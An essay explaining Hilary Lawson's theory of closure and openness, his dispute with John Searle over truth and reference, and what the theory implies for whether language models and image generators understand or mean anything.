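# Hilary Lawson's theory of closure and the question of machine understanding

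## What Lawson means by closure and openness

Hilary Lawson is an English philosopher whose theory of closure aims to explain how people make sense of the world, and act in it, without describing it. He began a doctorate at Balliol College, Oxford, on self-reference, the trouble that arises when a claim applies to itself. That work grew into his first philosophical book, *Reflexivity: The Post-Modern Predicament* (1985). He also made television documentaries, and he spent more than a decade writing *Closure* (2001), the main statement of the theory. In 2008 he founded the Institute of Art and Ideas, which runs the HowTheLightGetsIn philosophy festivals. He is still the institute's editorial director, according to the *Biography* on his website.

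Lawson holds that the world is open, that our senses, thought and language close it into things, and that words can have meaning without naming anything that was there beforehand. The claim about words is relevant to machines because people who deny that a machine understands language often argue that nothing connects its words to the world.

### The problem of self-reference

Lawson argues against realism, the view that the world has a structure independent of us and that our statements can describe it correctly. Realism needs an account of reference, the relation by which a word supposedly picks out something in the world, and in *The Poetic Strategy* (2008) Lawson argued that nobody has one. He quoted the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who thought the attempt to connect language to the world lay "in tatters". He also cited Ludwig Wittgenstein's conclusion in the *Tractatus* that such an account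 is impossible because it would have to stand outside language. Wittgenstein's argument, if it works, is the stronger of the two, because Putnam's remark shows at most that philosophers have failed so far.

It is hard to reject realism without seeming to contradict yourself. Someone who says "there is no truth" seems to offer that sentence as a truth. The more cautious claim that we cannot describe the world still looks like a description of the world, or at least of our place in it. Lawson thinks that Nietzsche, Heidegger, Derrida and Wittgenstein all ran into this problem, and that they turned towards poetry because of it, as a way to speak without asserting anything.

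He does not think the move succeeds. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who took part in two of Lawson's films, held that all language is poetic. Lawson objects that if Rorty meant this as a plain statement of what language is really like, he broke his own rule. If he meant it some other way, he needed a theory of how it could mean anything specific, and he never gave one.

Lawson calls his position non-realism, and in later writing post-realism. He distinguishes it from anti-realism because the non-realist denies that anyone could say what ultimately exists, and so has no alternative list of what exists to offer. But he accepts that the non-realist must also explain how people can mean things and act successfully with no access to how things are. In an April 2023 essay for the magazine *New Humanist*, Lawson gave examples of this success. People find their way home with a map, invent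 vaccines and put satellites into space. The puzzle is why any of this works if their theories do not describe an objective reality.

### Openness, closure, material and texture

Lawson uses "openness" to mean the world apart from how we hold it, which is undivided and not a collection of things. The *Reality* page of his website describes it more positively as "a space of unlimited potential". The negative wording is the safer guide, but even "undivided" can only point to openness, because any description would already hold it as something.

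Lawson uses "closure" for both the process of holding what is open as some particular thing and the result of that process. On his account, the sea, the sky, atoms and histories are ways in which we close the openness of the world, rather than things we find ready-made. He prefers the verb "realise", in the old sense of making something real. A closure realises material, which is the thing or feature that we then take the world to contain.

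In the 2001 book Lawson adds that closure realises texture along with material, and texture is harder to pin down. He holds that it accompanies every closure, so that the boundary of knowledge runs through each thing we know as well as around the outside of a science. He also holds that we never experience openness itself, since we can experience only what we have closed, but that texture becomes easier to reach where our closures give out. The likeliest reading is that texture is the unexhausted side of a closure, the sense that there is more here than we have so far held. Somebody looking at a wooden table has the table as material. That the grain would show further detail on a closer look, and further detail again under a lens, belongs to its texture. (The table is an illustration and not Lawson's.)

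His own example is a pattern of dots in which a person comes to see a face. The dots have not moved, but there is now a face where there had been only dots. Lawson treats the face as the combined outcome of sensory and linguistic closure, and he is mainly interested in what it allows. The person can find the face again, cut it out, copy it or change it. Before seeing it, the same person might have made the same cuts, but would have produced the outline of a face only by accident. Lawson uses the term "intervention" for acting purposefully by means of a closure, and he contrasts it with the passive way in which a falling stone affects what it hits. He judges closures by the interventions they make possible, not by their truth.

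A realist will object that the dots already had an arrangement, which is why people see a face there and not a teapot. Lawson agrees that closures are constrained. According to the introduction to his 2025 essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, reality constrains closures even though they do not describe it. But he also insists that closures have nothing in common with openness, and it is not obvious how openness could constrain a closure while sharing nothing with it. Part of his answer is that our senses respond to the world and do not observe it. On his account, we hold our responses as things and then find out what follows by acting. The dots cannot settle the matter because they are already material, so the example shows one closure built on another. Any example would have the same limitation, because nobody can exhibit openness before closure.

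### The layers

Closures build on other closures. According to the book extracts in Psybertron's *Continuing Closure*, a blogger's notes on the book, the lowest layer is preliminary closure, by which an organism turns the flux of openness into an array of possible particularities. The result is a set of distinct responses that are not yet combined. At the next level, the organism holds several of these "as one", and new material appears with them. The blogger adds that this material arises in the process and was not inherent in the preliminary closures. This fits the example of the dots seen as a face, since the face is not in any one dot.

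Sensory closure turns preliminary closures into what we see, hear or feel, such as an edge, a colour or a tone. Intersensory closure turns the results of different senses into a single thing. For example, when someone sees a kettle, hears it and burns a finger on it, each sense delivers something different, but the result is one kettle. Lawson holds that other people encourage and direct us in forming intersensory closures, and that they act on closures of their own when they direct us.

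The highest layer is linguistic closure, which people realise through marks, the written or spoken signs available to everyone in a culture. Lawson describes two operations. In practical linguistic closure, a person holds a mark as one with some part of sensory experience, as when a child learns to call the animal in the garden a dog. This produces a meaning that the word and the experience share. In formal linguistic closure, a person holds one mark as another, so that words combine to produce material that no single word supplied.

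Even a single word involves formal closure. Nobody meets the same dog in the same way twice, so the word "dog" rests on many different practical closures. To give the word one meaning, a person must hold these differences as one, which is a further closure. Lawson attributes much of the power of language to formal closure, because it lets people realise new material by combining marks, without anything new in front of them. Other people's closures have already shaped those marks.

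### Words and metaphors

On the *Language* page of his website, Hilary Lawson argues that through language we hold the world *as* objects, whereas much twentieth-century philosophy of language started from the idea that words refer to objects. For Lawson, the word "tree" is one way to hold openness, and there is no tree before we hold it that way. He concludes that meaning and understanding do not depend on reference or truth, a claim he has defended in debate with the American philosopher John Searle, among others.

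For the same reason, Lawson treats metaphor as basic and literal meaning as derivative. He thinks language always involves holding one thing as another. This reverses the usual view, on which a word has a literal meaning first and a metaphor borrows it for some other purpose. Presumably a way of holding the world comes to seem literal once a whole community has used it long enough to stop noticing it, though this is an inference from what he writes elsewhere about habit and upbringing.

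Lawson's reading of T. S. Eliot's *Four Quartets* illustrates the idea. He finds three pictures of time in the poems: the present moment, which is all we ever have; a river that carries us along; and a sea that stretches before and after us. Although they seem incompatible, he asks readers to take each as a precise description of experience rather than as decoration. He then applies the theory to his own criticism, asking readers to treat it as "a temporary way of holding" the poems.

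Putting metaphor first raises an obvious worry. Calling time a river is informative because the listener already knows what a river is. If "river" is a metaphor too, the listener seems to need some earlier understanding to make sense of it. Lawson can reply that this understanding comes from the lower layers, since a person has sensory closures of cold, moving water before having any word for it. But a sensory closure is not a metaphor in any familiar sense, so "metaphor" needs a much broader meaning to cover both.

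### Closure machines

Other organisms also have the layers of closure below language. Lawson's 2001 book contains the line "All forms of life … are closure machines", as copied by the blogger Psybertron, who disliked the mechanical image and suggested saying that all organisms operate by closure. Lawson also writes in the book that the function of closure for living things is to intervene in openness, not to provide experience. A bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to qualify, although the example is not Lawson's, and the definition does not require the bacterium to have any subjective experience.

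Lawson used the phrase more narrowly in an interview with Jonny Thomson for the website Big Think: "I sometimes describe humans as closure machines." He added that we have evolved to make closures, and that we hold things as we do in order to achieve things. He does not seem to have changed his mind, since his website still credits all living organisms with similar principles and the interview was about how people see the world. But the shift in emphasis matters, because applying the phrase to humans brings in words, upbringing and the possibility of seeing things differently, while applying it to all life describes a very general way of coping with an environment.

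The conversation about a tree illustrates the human case. Thomson said that he could not help seeing a tree as a tree, and Lawson replied that he could, very easily. Adults correct a child who takes the thing for a swing, and the child grows up seeing a tree. Somebody in the past found this a useful way to hold it, and later generations learned the habit, but there are indefinitely many other ways. The example shows well how a closure spreads, but it is weaker evidence that the closure is entirely optional, because a child who swings from a branch and a forester who measures the trunk differ over what the tree is for but agree about where it is and that it will bear weight.

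Thomson, rather than Lawson, compares closure to the "affordances" of the psychologist James J. Gibson, who argued that we see objects as opportunities for action, and to Wittgenstein's drawing that a viewer can see as a duck or as a rabbit but never as both at once. Thomson says "interpretation" would be the wrong word because it suggests something conscious that we could easily change, whereas a closure often feels, in the moment, like the way things are. On his account, nobody can stay open for long, and we can only move from one closure to the next.

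### The appeal to neuroscience

Lawson has drawn on brain science for support. In the *New Humanist* essay he quoted Beau Lotto, who used optical illusions to argue that brains evolved to deliver what is useful for survival and not to sense reality; Donald Hoffman, who compares what we see to the icons on a computer desktop; and David Eagleman, who calls reality an illusion that our brains keep up. In *Reality, Closure and the illusion of truth*, from October 2025, Lawson again appealed to neuroscientists, in general terms, for the view that our theories do not name or describe the underlying stuff of reality. He argued that we divide the world into things, characteristics and relationships because human thought has that structure. On his account, the mistake is hard to notice because all thinking requires us to apply identities, so we seem to find things wherever we look.

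The science supports a weaker conclusion than the one Lawson draws. Experiments with illusions show that perception is selective and shaped by usefulness. But a selective sense can still track something real, and a desktop icon is useful only because it corresponds to something in the computer. Citing neuroscience is also awkward for Lawson, since on his theory brains and neurons are closures too. He could reply that neuroscience is a successful closure and that realists, who take it at face value, should be troubled by its implications. That reply would challenge realists on their own terms, but it would not provide independent evidence for closure.

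Lawson cites Hoffman in support of his view but disagrees with him on one point. Hoffman has considered the idea that reality is fundamentally consciousness. Lawson calls that search "a wild goose chase", because an account of a hidden mental reality would come from the same limited human standpoint as the account it replaced.

### Why closures fail

No closure is final. Reviewing *Closure* for *Philosophy Now*, Sam Nico took its main point to be that our conceptual structures "are destined to be incomplete". By Lawson's definitions, a closure holds as one fixed thing what is not a thing at all, so it always leaves something out, and what it leaves out eventually causes problems. Lawson writes that material has to look stable, but that a closer look reveals flux underneath.

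Lawson's clearest example comes from physics. People once thought of matter as tiny indivisible atoms. Closer study revealed protons and neutrons, then quarks, and finally fields and energy, with none of the solid stuff that the atom was meant to explain. A realist would describe this as a series of better approximations to the truth. Lawson describes it as a series of closures, each of which let people do more than the last, without approaching any end point. The history of physics fits both descriptions, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

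People can keep using a closure after it fails. Thomson gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which physicists have known for a century to be at best incomplete but which still works for throwing a ball or launching a satellite. Failure does lead people to look for another closure. Lawson can therefore deny that observation and reasoning uncover reality and still recommend more of both, because they show where a closure works and where it breaks down. In his view, people search for closure through science, logic and mathematics, while art in its contemporary sense offers marks that resist every attempt to close them. Lawson has tried to make such art himself with what he calls video paintings, moving images that have no story.

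Lawson proposes to escape the trap he found in Nietzsche and Rorty by applying the theory of closure to itself. He offers "the world is open" as a way of holding our situation that lets us do things we could not do otherwise, rather than as a correct description, and he expects other people to produce different ones. The sentence therefore does not contradict itself in the way that "there is no truth" does. But it must be justified by its usefulness, and anyone who asks whether it really is useful seems to be asking for a plain fact.

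## Whether meaning can do without reference and truth

Many arguments that machines do not understand language depend on reference. A program trained on text has processed the word "hamburger" many times but has never encountered a hamburger, so nothing seems to connect the word to the thing. This is a serious argument if meaning requires reference. But if Lawson is right, it fails, because human words do not refer to ready-made things either, and people still mean something by them. Its failure would not show that machines understand, since they could still lack whatever gives human words their meaning.

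In 2015 Lawson debated truth with John Searle, who is best known for denying that a computer could understand anything just by running a program. The historian Hannah Dawson also took part. The Brains Blog republished the film of the debate as *After the End of Truth*. The film caused "something of a storm", according to *Ultimate Proof* in IAI News, and the magazine gave Lawson and Searle a right of reply.

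### Searle's defence of objective truth

Searle's reply, reprinted as *Searle on Realism vs Relativism* (2016), separates two senses of "objective": an epistemic sense, which concerns knowledge, and an ontological sense, which concerns existence. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is epistemically objective because people can settle it as a matter of fact, whereas "Rembrandt was the greatest painter that ever lived" is a matter of opinion. Mountains and molecules are ontologically objective because they exist whether or not anyone experiences them, whereas a pain exists only while somebody feels it.

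Searle thinks relativists confuse ontological subjectivity with epistemic subjectivity. Every statement comes from a conscious person with a point of view, and that point of view is ontologically subjective. It does not follow that the statement is a mere opinion, or that it is about something in the speaker's mind.

Searle also argues from disquotation, the principle that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If the truth of that sentence holds only relative to me, then snow's being white also holds only relative to me, and the same goes for everything else I could say. The only reality I could reach would be my own. Searle concludes that there is no stable position between objective truth and solipsism, the doctrine that nothing exists except my own reality.

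This argument works better against the undergraduates Searle has in mind than against Lawson, who also thinks relativism is incoherent. Lawson could accept disquotation as a rule for using the word "true", since anyone who holds what is in front of them as white snow will call the sentence true. The rule doesn't settle whether there was snow, as snow, before anyone held it that way. Lawson's closures aren't private either, because people learn them from one another through shared marks. He does have to accept that snow depends on closure, which he regards as the point of the theory, though Searle would regard it as absurd.

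### Rembrandt's date of birth

In *Searle vs Lawson*, Lawson replied that Searle's distinction already assumes that objectivity is possible. He complained that realists have no credible theory of how language connects to the world, and so fall back on sentences that seem too obvious to dispute. He argued that these sentences persuade us because they belong to a web of socially agreed closures. He then criticized Searle's example.

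He began with the calendar. The Chinese, Islamic, Julian and Gregorian calendars give different dates for the same birth. "1606" also depends on the date of Christ's birth, which is open to dispute. Calendars are built from days and years, which depend on comparing the movements of the sun and the earth. Lawson holds that time is the result of such comparisons and not an ultimate measure, so different comparisons would yield different measures. Finally, he turned to the word "born". An art historian might say that the baby arrived in 1606 but that the great artist was not born until at least the 1630s. A cultural theorist might open a lecture by saying that Rembrandt was born with the first cave paintings, some 35,000 years ago.

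All this shows that the sentence depends on conventions, but a sentence can depend on conventions and still be true. Two calendars can give the same summer different numbers without disagreeing, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers can give different numbers for the same temperature. An error about the birth of Christ makes no difference either, because the calendar counts from an agreed year, whatever happened in it. Once people have fixed the calendar and the sense of "born", they cannot choose the answer. If a historian found a parish register that put the birth in 1607, it would be evidence against Searle's sentence, even though no convention had changed.

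The argument about "born" is weaker still. As a reader commented beneath the article, changing the meaning of a word is no argument against the original sentence. Lawson does not think literal meanings come first, so he would not accept that the art historian's use departs from the real one. But even if neither use comes first, the sentence makes a different claim in each, and both claims could be true.

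Lawson's best response is that every part of the example depends on convention. The register, the baby and the year are closures too, so no bare fact lies underneath them. That may be right, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the world is divided into years before we describe it. But Searle needs to claim only that a statement made from a perspective can still be correct, and the example does not refute this.

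### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle targeted the work of Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't include this fact, because it also held general information about restaurants. Some researchers claimed that the program literally understood the story.

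To test the claim, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself:

1. He sits locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside hand him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch, with rules in English for matching the two by the shapes of the characters.
2. A third batch arrives, with more rules for which characters to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers.
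3. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, equally well.
4. He understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

Searle later turned this into a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives in its 1984 version. Programs are purely formal, meaning they work on symbols by shape alone (syntax). Human minds have contents, or meanings (semantics). Syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough for minds. The room is meant to support the third premise, that syntax is not enough for semantics.

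Lawson must reject the premise about human minds, at least as Searle understands it. For Searle, his English differs from his Chinese because he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas in Chinese he knows only that one squiggle follows another. If semantics means reference, Lawson denies that people have semantics in any language.

Lawson could keep the premise by taking "contents" to mean what a person realises by holding a mark as one with part of their experience. He could then agree with Searle that syntax is not enough. The man in the room never holds a Chinese character as one with the sight or taste of food, and he realises from it only a shape to match with other shapes. This reading is an inference from the theory. If it is right, the Chinese Room argument does not need reference, and Lawson can agree that the man lacks something while rejecting Searle's account of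 what he lacks.

Lawson can also accept, with a qualification, that programs are purely formal. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers object that a running computer is a physical system and not just syntax. Chalmers parodies Searle's reasoning by arguing that, because a recipe is only syntax and syntax is not enough for crumbliness, following a recipe could never produce a crumbly cake. Lawson has his own reason to sympathise with these critics, because openness contains no symbols. On his theory, "formal" must describe how engineers hold the machine, and it cannot determine what the machine can do.

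How much Lawson gains by rejecting reference therefore depends on whom he is arguing against. Around the time of Searle's paper, many philosophers came to think that words refer through causal connections with the world. Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, fed a simulated world by a computer, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats. A similar argument would deny meaning to a machine that has only text, but that argument fails if meaning does not need reference.

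Searle's own view is harder to challenge by giving up reference. When critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, he answered that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who defended computational theories of mind, replied that a man inside the robot's head may be the wrong causal connection between the symbols and the world, and that his failure to understand does not show that every connection would fail. But Searle held that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain, or of something with equivalent powers, and in later work he tied it closely to consciousness. Someone who gave up reference could keep both requirements.

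### Whether the theory states a truth after all

"The world is open" sounds like a truth about reality, so Searle's dilemma for relativists seems to apply to it. If the sentence is objectively true, there is at least one objective truth and there may be more. If it is only an opinion, nobody has more reason to accept it than its opposite. Lawson rejects both options and offers the sentence as a useful way of holding our situation.

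In *In defence of realism*, the British philosopher Timothy Williamson makes that refusal look unnecessary. He starts from Aristotle's principle that you speak truly when you say that something is the case and it is the case. He thinks talk of correspondence with the facts is at best a picture of this point. He can therefore admit that nobody has explained how language connects to the world and still say that "The patient is infected with Covid-19" is true if, and only if, the patient is infected. Lawson's main complaint against realism has little force against this version. However, the principle assumes that the speaker has said something about a patient, and in the case of machines, people dispute what makes a string of words mean anything.

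Lawson believes that realism has its own problem with self-reference. In *Post-realism*, he points to the paradoxes that defeated Bertrand Russell's account of mathematics and the positivists' definitions of truth. Williamson concedes that such paradoxes are difficult. If I say "I am not speaking truly", I seem to be speaking truly if I am not, and not speaking truly if I am. Williamson suggests that the speaker may have uttered a grammatical sentence without making a statement, and he credits the logicians Alfred Tarski and Saul Kripke with progress towards a rigorous theory. In *In defence of post-realism*, Lawson answers that Tarski avoids the paradox only by forbidding any language to contain its own word for truth, which defines the problem away. For Lawson, the real difficulty is that language would have to stand outside itself to describe its relation to the world.

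Lawson is right about Tarski's restriction, but his wider conclusion needs more support. The sentence "The English word 'snow' refers to snow" is about both language and the world, and it produces no paradox. Lawson would have to show that a general account of how language relates to the world must fail even though this sentence does not. Even if he did, the result would count against realism without showing that his own theory avoids the same problem.

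Lawson's better defence is to stay consistent. If asked whether the theory of closure really is useful, he can tell people to try it, and whatever they report will be a further closure for others to act on. This creates a regress, but perhaps a harmless one, since people manage to act without reaching the end of it. However, "Realism has failed" can then mean only that realism is a poor tool, and many scientists seem to use it successfully.

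Williamson also objected that without truth there is no falsity. Lawson, discussing Holocaust denial and Donald Trump's claimed election win, answers that we should show such opinions to be worthless for engaging with the world. But a false story can be extremely useful to the people who spread it. In a review of the 2001 book, Nico made a related complaint, that the theory finds closures everywhere but offers no way to criticise any of them. He wrote that it treats finance as an effective means of intervention but leaves out the few who hold the wealth. He found no reference to ethics in the book and thought that, on its account, even Stalin and Hitler were "particular forms of closure". The book also had admirers, and HowTheLightGetsIn quotes Alan Montefiore of Oxford calling it "a quite astonishing achievement". But Nico's complaint identifies a real gap, because a theory that replaces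 truth with usefulness needs an account of whose uses count.

Lawson counters that faith in a single objective truth leads to conflict, since commentators at both the *New York Times* and Fox News tend to be sure that their own view is correct. That is a reason for humility about what we know, and Williamson could agree with it, because he separates truth from knowledge and stresses how much we do not know.

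### The success of science

The best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if our theories did not describe reality, as the billing for Lawson's HowTheLightGetsIn talk *Beyond the Reality Illusion* puts it. Lawson replies that theories are tools.

The answer is incomplete, because tools also work for reasons. A key opens a lock without describing it, but only because its shape suits the lock. Lawson could add that people discard theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to work. This explains why we have successful theories, but not why a theory chosen for one set of problems also works for new ones. In 1846 astronomers used Newton's mechanics to work out where an unseen planet should be, and found Neptune close to the predicted place.

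But Newton's mechanics also helps Lawson, since physicists no longer accept it as a correct account of gravity. A theory can make a startling prediction and still be wrong about what the world contains. Realists usually reply that Newton's theory was approximately true, but they must then say which parts were. The success of science gives good reason to think that something in a theory matches how the world behaves, but weaker reason to believe in every object the theory mentions. Lawson needs to resist only the claim about objects.

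### How openness can constrain anything

Lawson seems to deny even the modest match when he says, on his website, that closure and openness have nothing in common. But he also needs reality to constrain closures, because otherwise any closure would work as well as any other. If openness constrains closures by letting some succeed and making others fail, we can learn something about openness from which ones succeed. David Morey, a reader who commented on the exchange with Searle, raised this objection when he asked whether we don't press nature for answers, and so give it a part in deciding which closures we accept.

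The most promising reply is that openness can constrain closures without resembling them. A stove causes the pain of a burn, though the pain is nothing like the stove. "Nothing in common" could then mean that closures never resemble openness, even though their success depends on it. But stoves and causes are both closures, so Lawson cannot use them to explain how openness acts on us from outside every closure. Kant faced much the same difficulty when he said that unknowable things in themselves affect our senses. Nico remarks that the book mentions Kant's idea only in passing.

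Lawson could also treat "reality constrains closures" as another closure, a useful way to make sense of being wrong. That would remove the contradiction, but the sentence would no longer explain why some closures fail. He would do better to drop the stronger claim and accept that different closures have different results in the world, however undivided it is. This commits him to a little realism but does not bring back reference, since a closure can succeed or fail without any of its words naming something that already existed.

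## What Lawson and his commentators have said about machines

Lawson has debated artificial intelligence in public for about ten years and has written almost nothing about it. The *Articles* page of his website, which runs to October 2025, lists no title about AI. The site's *Publications and Media* page, which also covers his books, lectures and debates, lists only one item about machines, a debate from 2017. The only other material is a few more festival events and an essay by another writer that applies closure to image generators.

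For most of the events, the only published text is the billing, which gives the question and the panel. Lawson may have helped write the billings, since he is editorial director of the festival that staged most of the events. But a billing poses a question for other people to debate, so it is little evidence of what he thinks.

### The debates

Lawson took part in the debate "What Machines Can't Do" with the philosopher David Chalmers and the computer scientist Kate Devlin. His own list dates the debate to 2017, but *What Machines Can't Do*, the Blog of the APA post that republished the film, places it at the 2016 festival. The question for the panel was whether machines would soon match their makers, or whether real AI remained elusive "because we have misunderstood the nature of both thought and machines". The billing cited computers' struggles to identify a banana as evidence for the sceptics,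 but this was already out of date, since image classifiers of the time could label photographs of common fruit.

The suggestion that we have misunderstood thought would fit Lawson's view that philosophers go wrong when they treat thinking as a way of describing the world. But neither the blog nor the description of the ten-minute clip that the Institute of Art and Ideas posted in December 2017 as *Could Computers Overtake Humanity?* quotes any of the speakers, so they don't show whether he argued this on the day. One reader of the blog answered the title with the word "feel", and complained that the panel had given little weight to the way thinking depends on sensory experience. That complaint would be odd if aimed at Lawson, whose theory puts sensory closure underneath language, but it is only one viewer's impression.

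Two other debates are even less well documented, and their listings include none of Lawson's words. The Institute of Art and Ideas' page on Hilary Lawson lists "Rise of the Machines", an undated discussion with the philosopher Peter Hacker and the roboticist Alan Winfield, among others, about whether AI is a science fiction fantasy. For *The AI Illusion*, HowTheLightGetsIn put Lawson on a panel with Devlin, the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Laura Mersini-Houghton on Sunday 24 May, probably in 2020. The advertised question was whether to "give up on AI" and talk about automation and machine learning instead, or whether the AI revolution had already arrived.

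Lawson also discussed AI with Robert Lawrence Kuhn, host of the interview series Closer To Truth. The series' description of *Hilary Lawson & Robert Lawrence Kuhn* also lists nationalism, tribalism, social media and viewers' questions as topics. It gives no year, though the festival dates it advertises fit 2024, and it doesn't include any of Lawson's answers.

The event most likely to include a statement from Lawson about machines is *The consciousness test* (2024), from the Institute of Art and Ideas. The other speakers were the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder and the evolutionary biochemist Nick Lane. They started from Alan Turing's argument that a computer can think if we cannot distinguish its responses from a human's. In its billing, the Institute asked whether thought and consciousness are unobservable, so that no test could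 find them, or whether a modified Turing test could. It also raised the possibility that Turing's test was a rhetorical device that encouraged people to conclude that machines might one day think.

In March 2025 the institute released 50 minutes of the debate as a podcast, *Are machines already conscious?* A shorter clip, *How consciousness evolved*, followed in June 2026. The public part of the clip's transcript contains long statements by Hossenfelder and Lane but nothing by Lawson. According to a summary of the debate on Lane's website, current systems lack true understanding. The summary names no speaker and is labelled in a footnote as AI-generated, so this claim can't be reliably attributed to Lawson. Lawson presumably gave his view, since the moderator wanted an answer from every speaker, but no published text seems to quote it.

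The statements by Hossenfelder and Lane bear on the later question of what a machine might lack. Hossenfelder thinks consciousness is physical and emerges from the interactions of particles in the brain. She sees no particular reason why other parts could not replace those particles at some level. She thinks nobody can yet measure consciousness, but that one of its main ingredients is an observer who observes themselves, which she expects science could in principle quantify. She compared the Turing test to her child's first tooth, a sign of development that means little in itself.

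Lane said that the debate had confused consciousness with intelligence. He readily accepts that neural networks could be extremely intelligent. He wants to explain feelings, such as the pain of toothache, which he thinks evolved by natural selection because they were useful. He pointed out that the gases that anaesthetise people also stop single-celled protists from crawling about, which suggests to him that consciousness has something to do with being alive. A bacterium carries out about a billion reactions a second and somehow has to combine them into an overall appraisal of how it is doing and whether to move. Lane thinks that feeling begins there and has nothing to do with neural networks.

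Lane's bacterium looks much like the closure machines in Lawson's 2001 book. It responds to its surroundings as a single situation and acts on the result. But Lane credits it with the beginnings of feeling, which Lawson's definition does not require. If closure can occur without feeling, as Lane thinks intelligence can, then showing that a machine feels nothing would not show that it makes no closures. Neither man draws this inference in the published transcript.

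The most recent event, and the one most closely concerned with language models, is *The Hype and The Limits of AI*, a debate that HowTheLightGetsIn billed for 19 September 2026 with Lawson, the Oxford AI professor Michael Wooldridge, the Cambridge philosopher Audrey Borowski and the physicist Sabrina Pasterski. According to the critics in the billing, language models are "unintelligent word calculators" that are reaching their peak as human training data runs out. The forecast of a peak has not held up well so far. The billing's other question was whether intelligence needs something like a human body to connect it with the world, in which case the future of AI might lie in robots. In Lawson's theory, people learn words by holding them as one with what they see and touch, so it bears directly on that question. There seems to be no published recording or report of the debate, or confirmation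 that it took place.

### An essay on image generators

The fullest written application of closure to AI is *From "Openness" to Image*, an unsigned essay about image generators published in December 2025 on the blog Derrida for Linguists. The only work by Lawson it cites is his 2001 book, which long predates these systems, so the conclusions about machines are the essayist's own.

Many image generators start from random noise. A neural network trained on a huge number of captioned pictures removes the noise a little at a time, and the user's prompt guides each step until a picture is left. The essay doesn't describe this process, but its account is consistent with it. Before generation, it argues, there is no face, hand or sky, only a field of possibilities shaped by probabilities. The prompt and the network's internal weightings narrow what can appear until a coherent image forms. The image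 has to be plausible but need not depict anything that exists. The essay compares this with Lawson's view that knowledge is a matter of effective intervention rather than correspondence with the facts.

Then the image fails, with too many fingers on a hand or one face merging into another. The essay treats these errors as examples of Lawson's principle that closures always leave something out. People mostly hide such failures through habit and shared practices, and when they notice one, they experience it as confusion or mystery. The machine, by contrast, "does not encounter failure at all" and produces another image.

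The essay concludes that "AI instantiates the process of closure without meaning". It uses "instantiates" rather than "embodies" because "embodies" might suggest that the machine has experiences or intentions. The conclusion depends on the premise that closure, for Lawson, is an operation and not a mental state, so it can happen wherever something indeterminate settles into a form.

The premise is a fair reading of the 2001 book, but the essay's conclusion is much too broad. Water settles into a form when it freezes, and nobody would call an ice crystal a closure. Lawson's falling stone doesn't intervene in anything either. To exclude stones and ice, closure has to involve holding something *as* something, and the essay never shows that an image generator does this.

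The field of possibilities is not openness in Lawson's sense either, because openness is undivided and this field has human divisions throughout. A roulette wheel's result is undetermined until the wheel stops, but its numbered pockets are already there. Similarly, an image generator's training on pictures that people took, chose and captioned has already made some arrangements of pixels far more likely than others. Narrowing this field may still be a kind of closure, since people also build closures on earlier ones, but it does not start from the open world.

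Another question is who closes the finished image. In Lawson's example of the dots, a face appears when a person holds the dots as a face. A generated portrait is a grid of coloured points, and the person who looks at it does the same thing. The generator may have done something comparable, because it had to place two eyes and a mouth where a viewer would expect them, but a recognisable face is not enough to show that the machine made the closure. Similarly, using the portrait to sell insurance doesn't show that the machine is intervening, because the purpose is the advertiser's.

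The extra fingers are the weakest part of the essay's case. A six-fingered hand is wrong by the standard of the closure people already have for hands, and it tells us little about what any closure must leave out. Newer image generators were already producing fewer such hands when the essay appeared. If the extra fingers had come from an inherent limit of closure, better training should not have made them rarer. The essayist could reply that newer images fail in other ways, and they probably do. But then the principle that every closure leaves something out is so general that no improvement could count against it, and it doesn't help explain any particular mistake.

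### "Without meaning"

Lawson's theory allows closure without meaning in the ordinary linguistic sense, because the layers below language involve no marks. A bacterium would also make closures without meaning. The essay's phrase therefore can't distinguish machines from living things, although the essay uses it that way.

Image generators also learn during training which captions go with which visual patterns, so that the word "dog" in a prompt produces a picture of a dog. This at least resembles how a child learns to call the animal in the garden a dog. Anyone who thinks the machine's pairing is meaningless needs to explain what the child adds to it, and on Lawson's theory the answer cannot be that the child's word refers to the animal.

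The essay argues that AI reveals how far meaning depends on "the successful stabilization of form", which makes its own position harder to defend. If meaning depends mostly on this, a machine that stabilises forms has most of what meaning requires. The position is still consistent, since stabilising form can be necessary for meaning without being sufficient. But it then relies heavily on the remaining requirement, "lived openness", which the essay mentions only briefly.

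### Whose requirement is lived openness?

The phrase "lived openness" does not fit Lawson's theory very well. If it meant direct experience of the open world, people would lack it too, since on his account they experience only what they have closed. In the essay, it more likely refers to what happens when a closure fails and leaves a person puzzled, aware that there was more to the thing than they had held. That is close to what Lawson calls texture. Thomson also uses "openness" loosely when he asks how a festival of ideas can return us to a kind of openness, by which he seems to mean a readiness to see things differently.

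So the essayist has used part of Lawson's picture of human life to separate people from machines. Lawson's published work doesn't draw the line there. His 2001 book counts all forms of life as closure machines, including bacteria, and doesn't require them to be puzzled by anything. The editors' introduction to his October 2025 article starts the process at an even lower level, with the firing of neurons, which nobody experiences as such. The introduction also says that "our minds" close the openness of the world, but it is about human beings and doesn't settle whether anything without a mind could do so.

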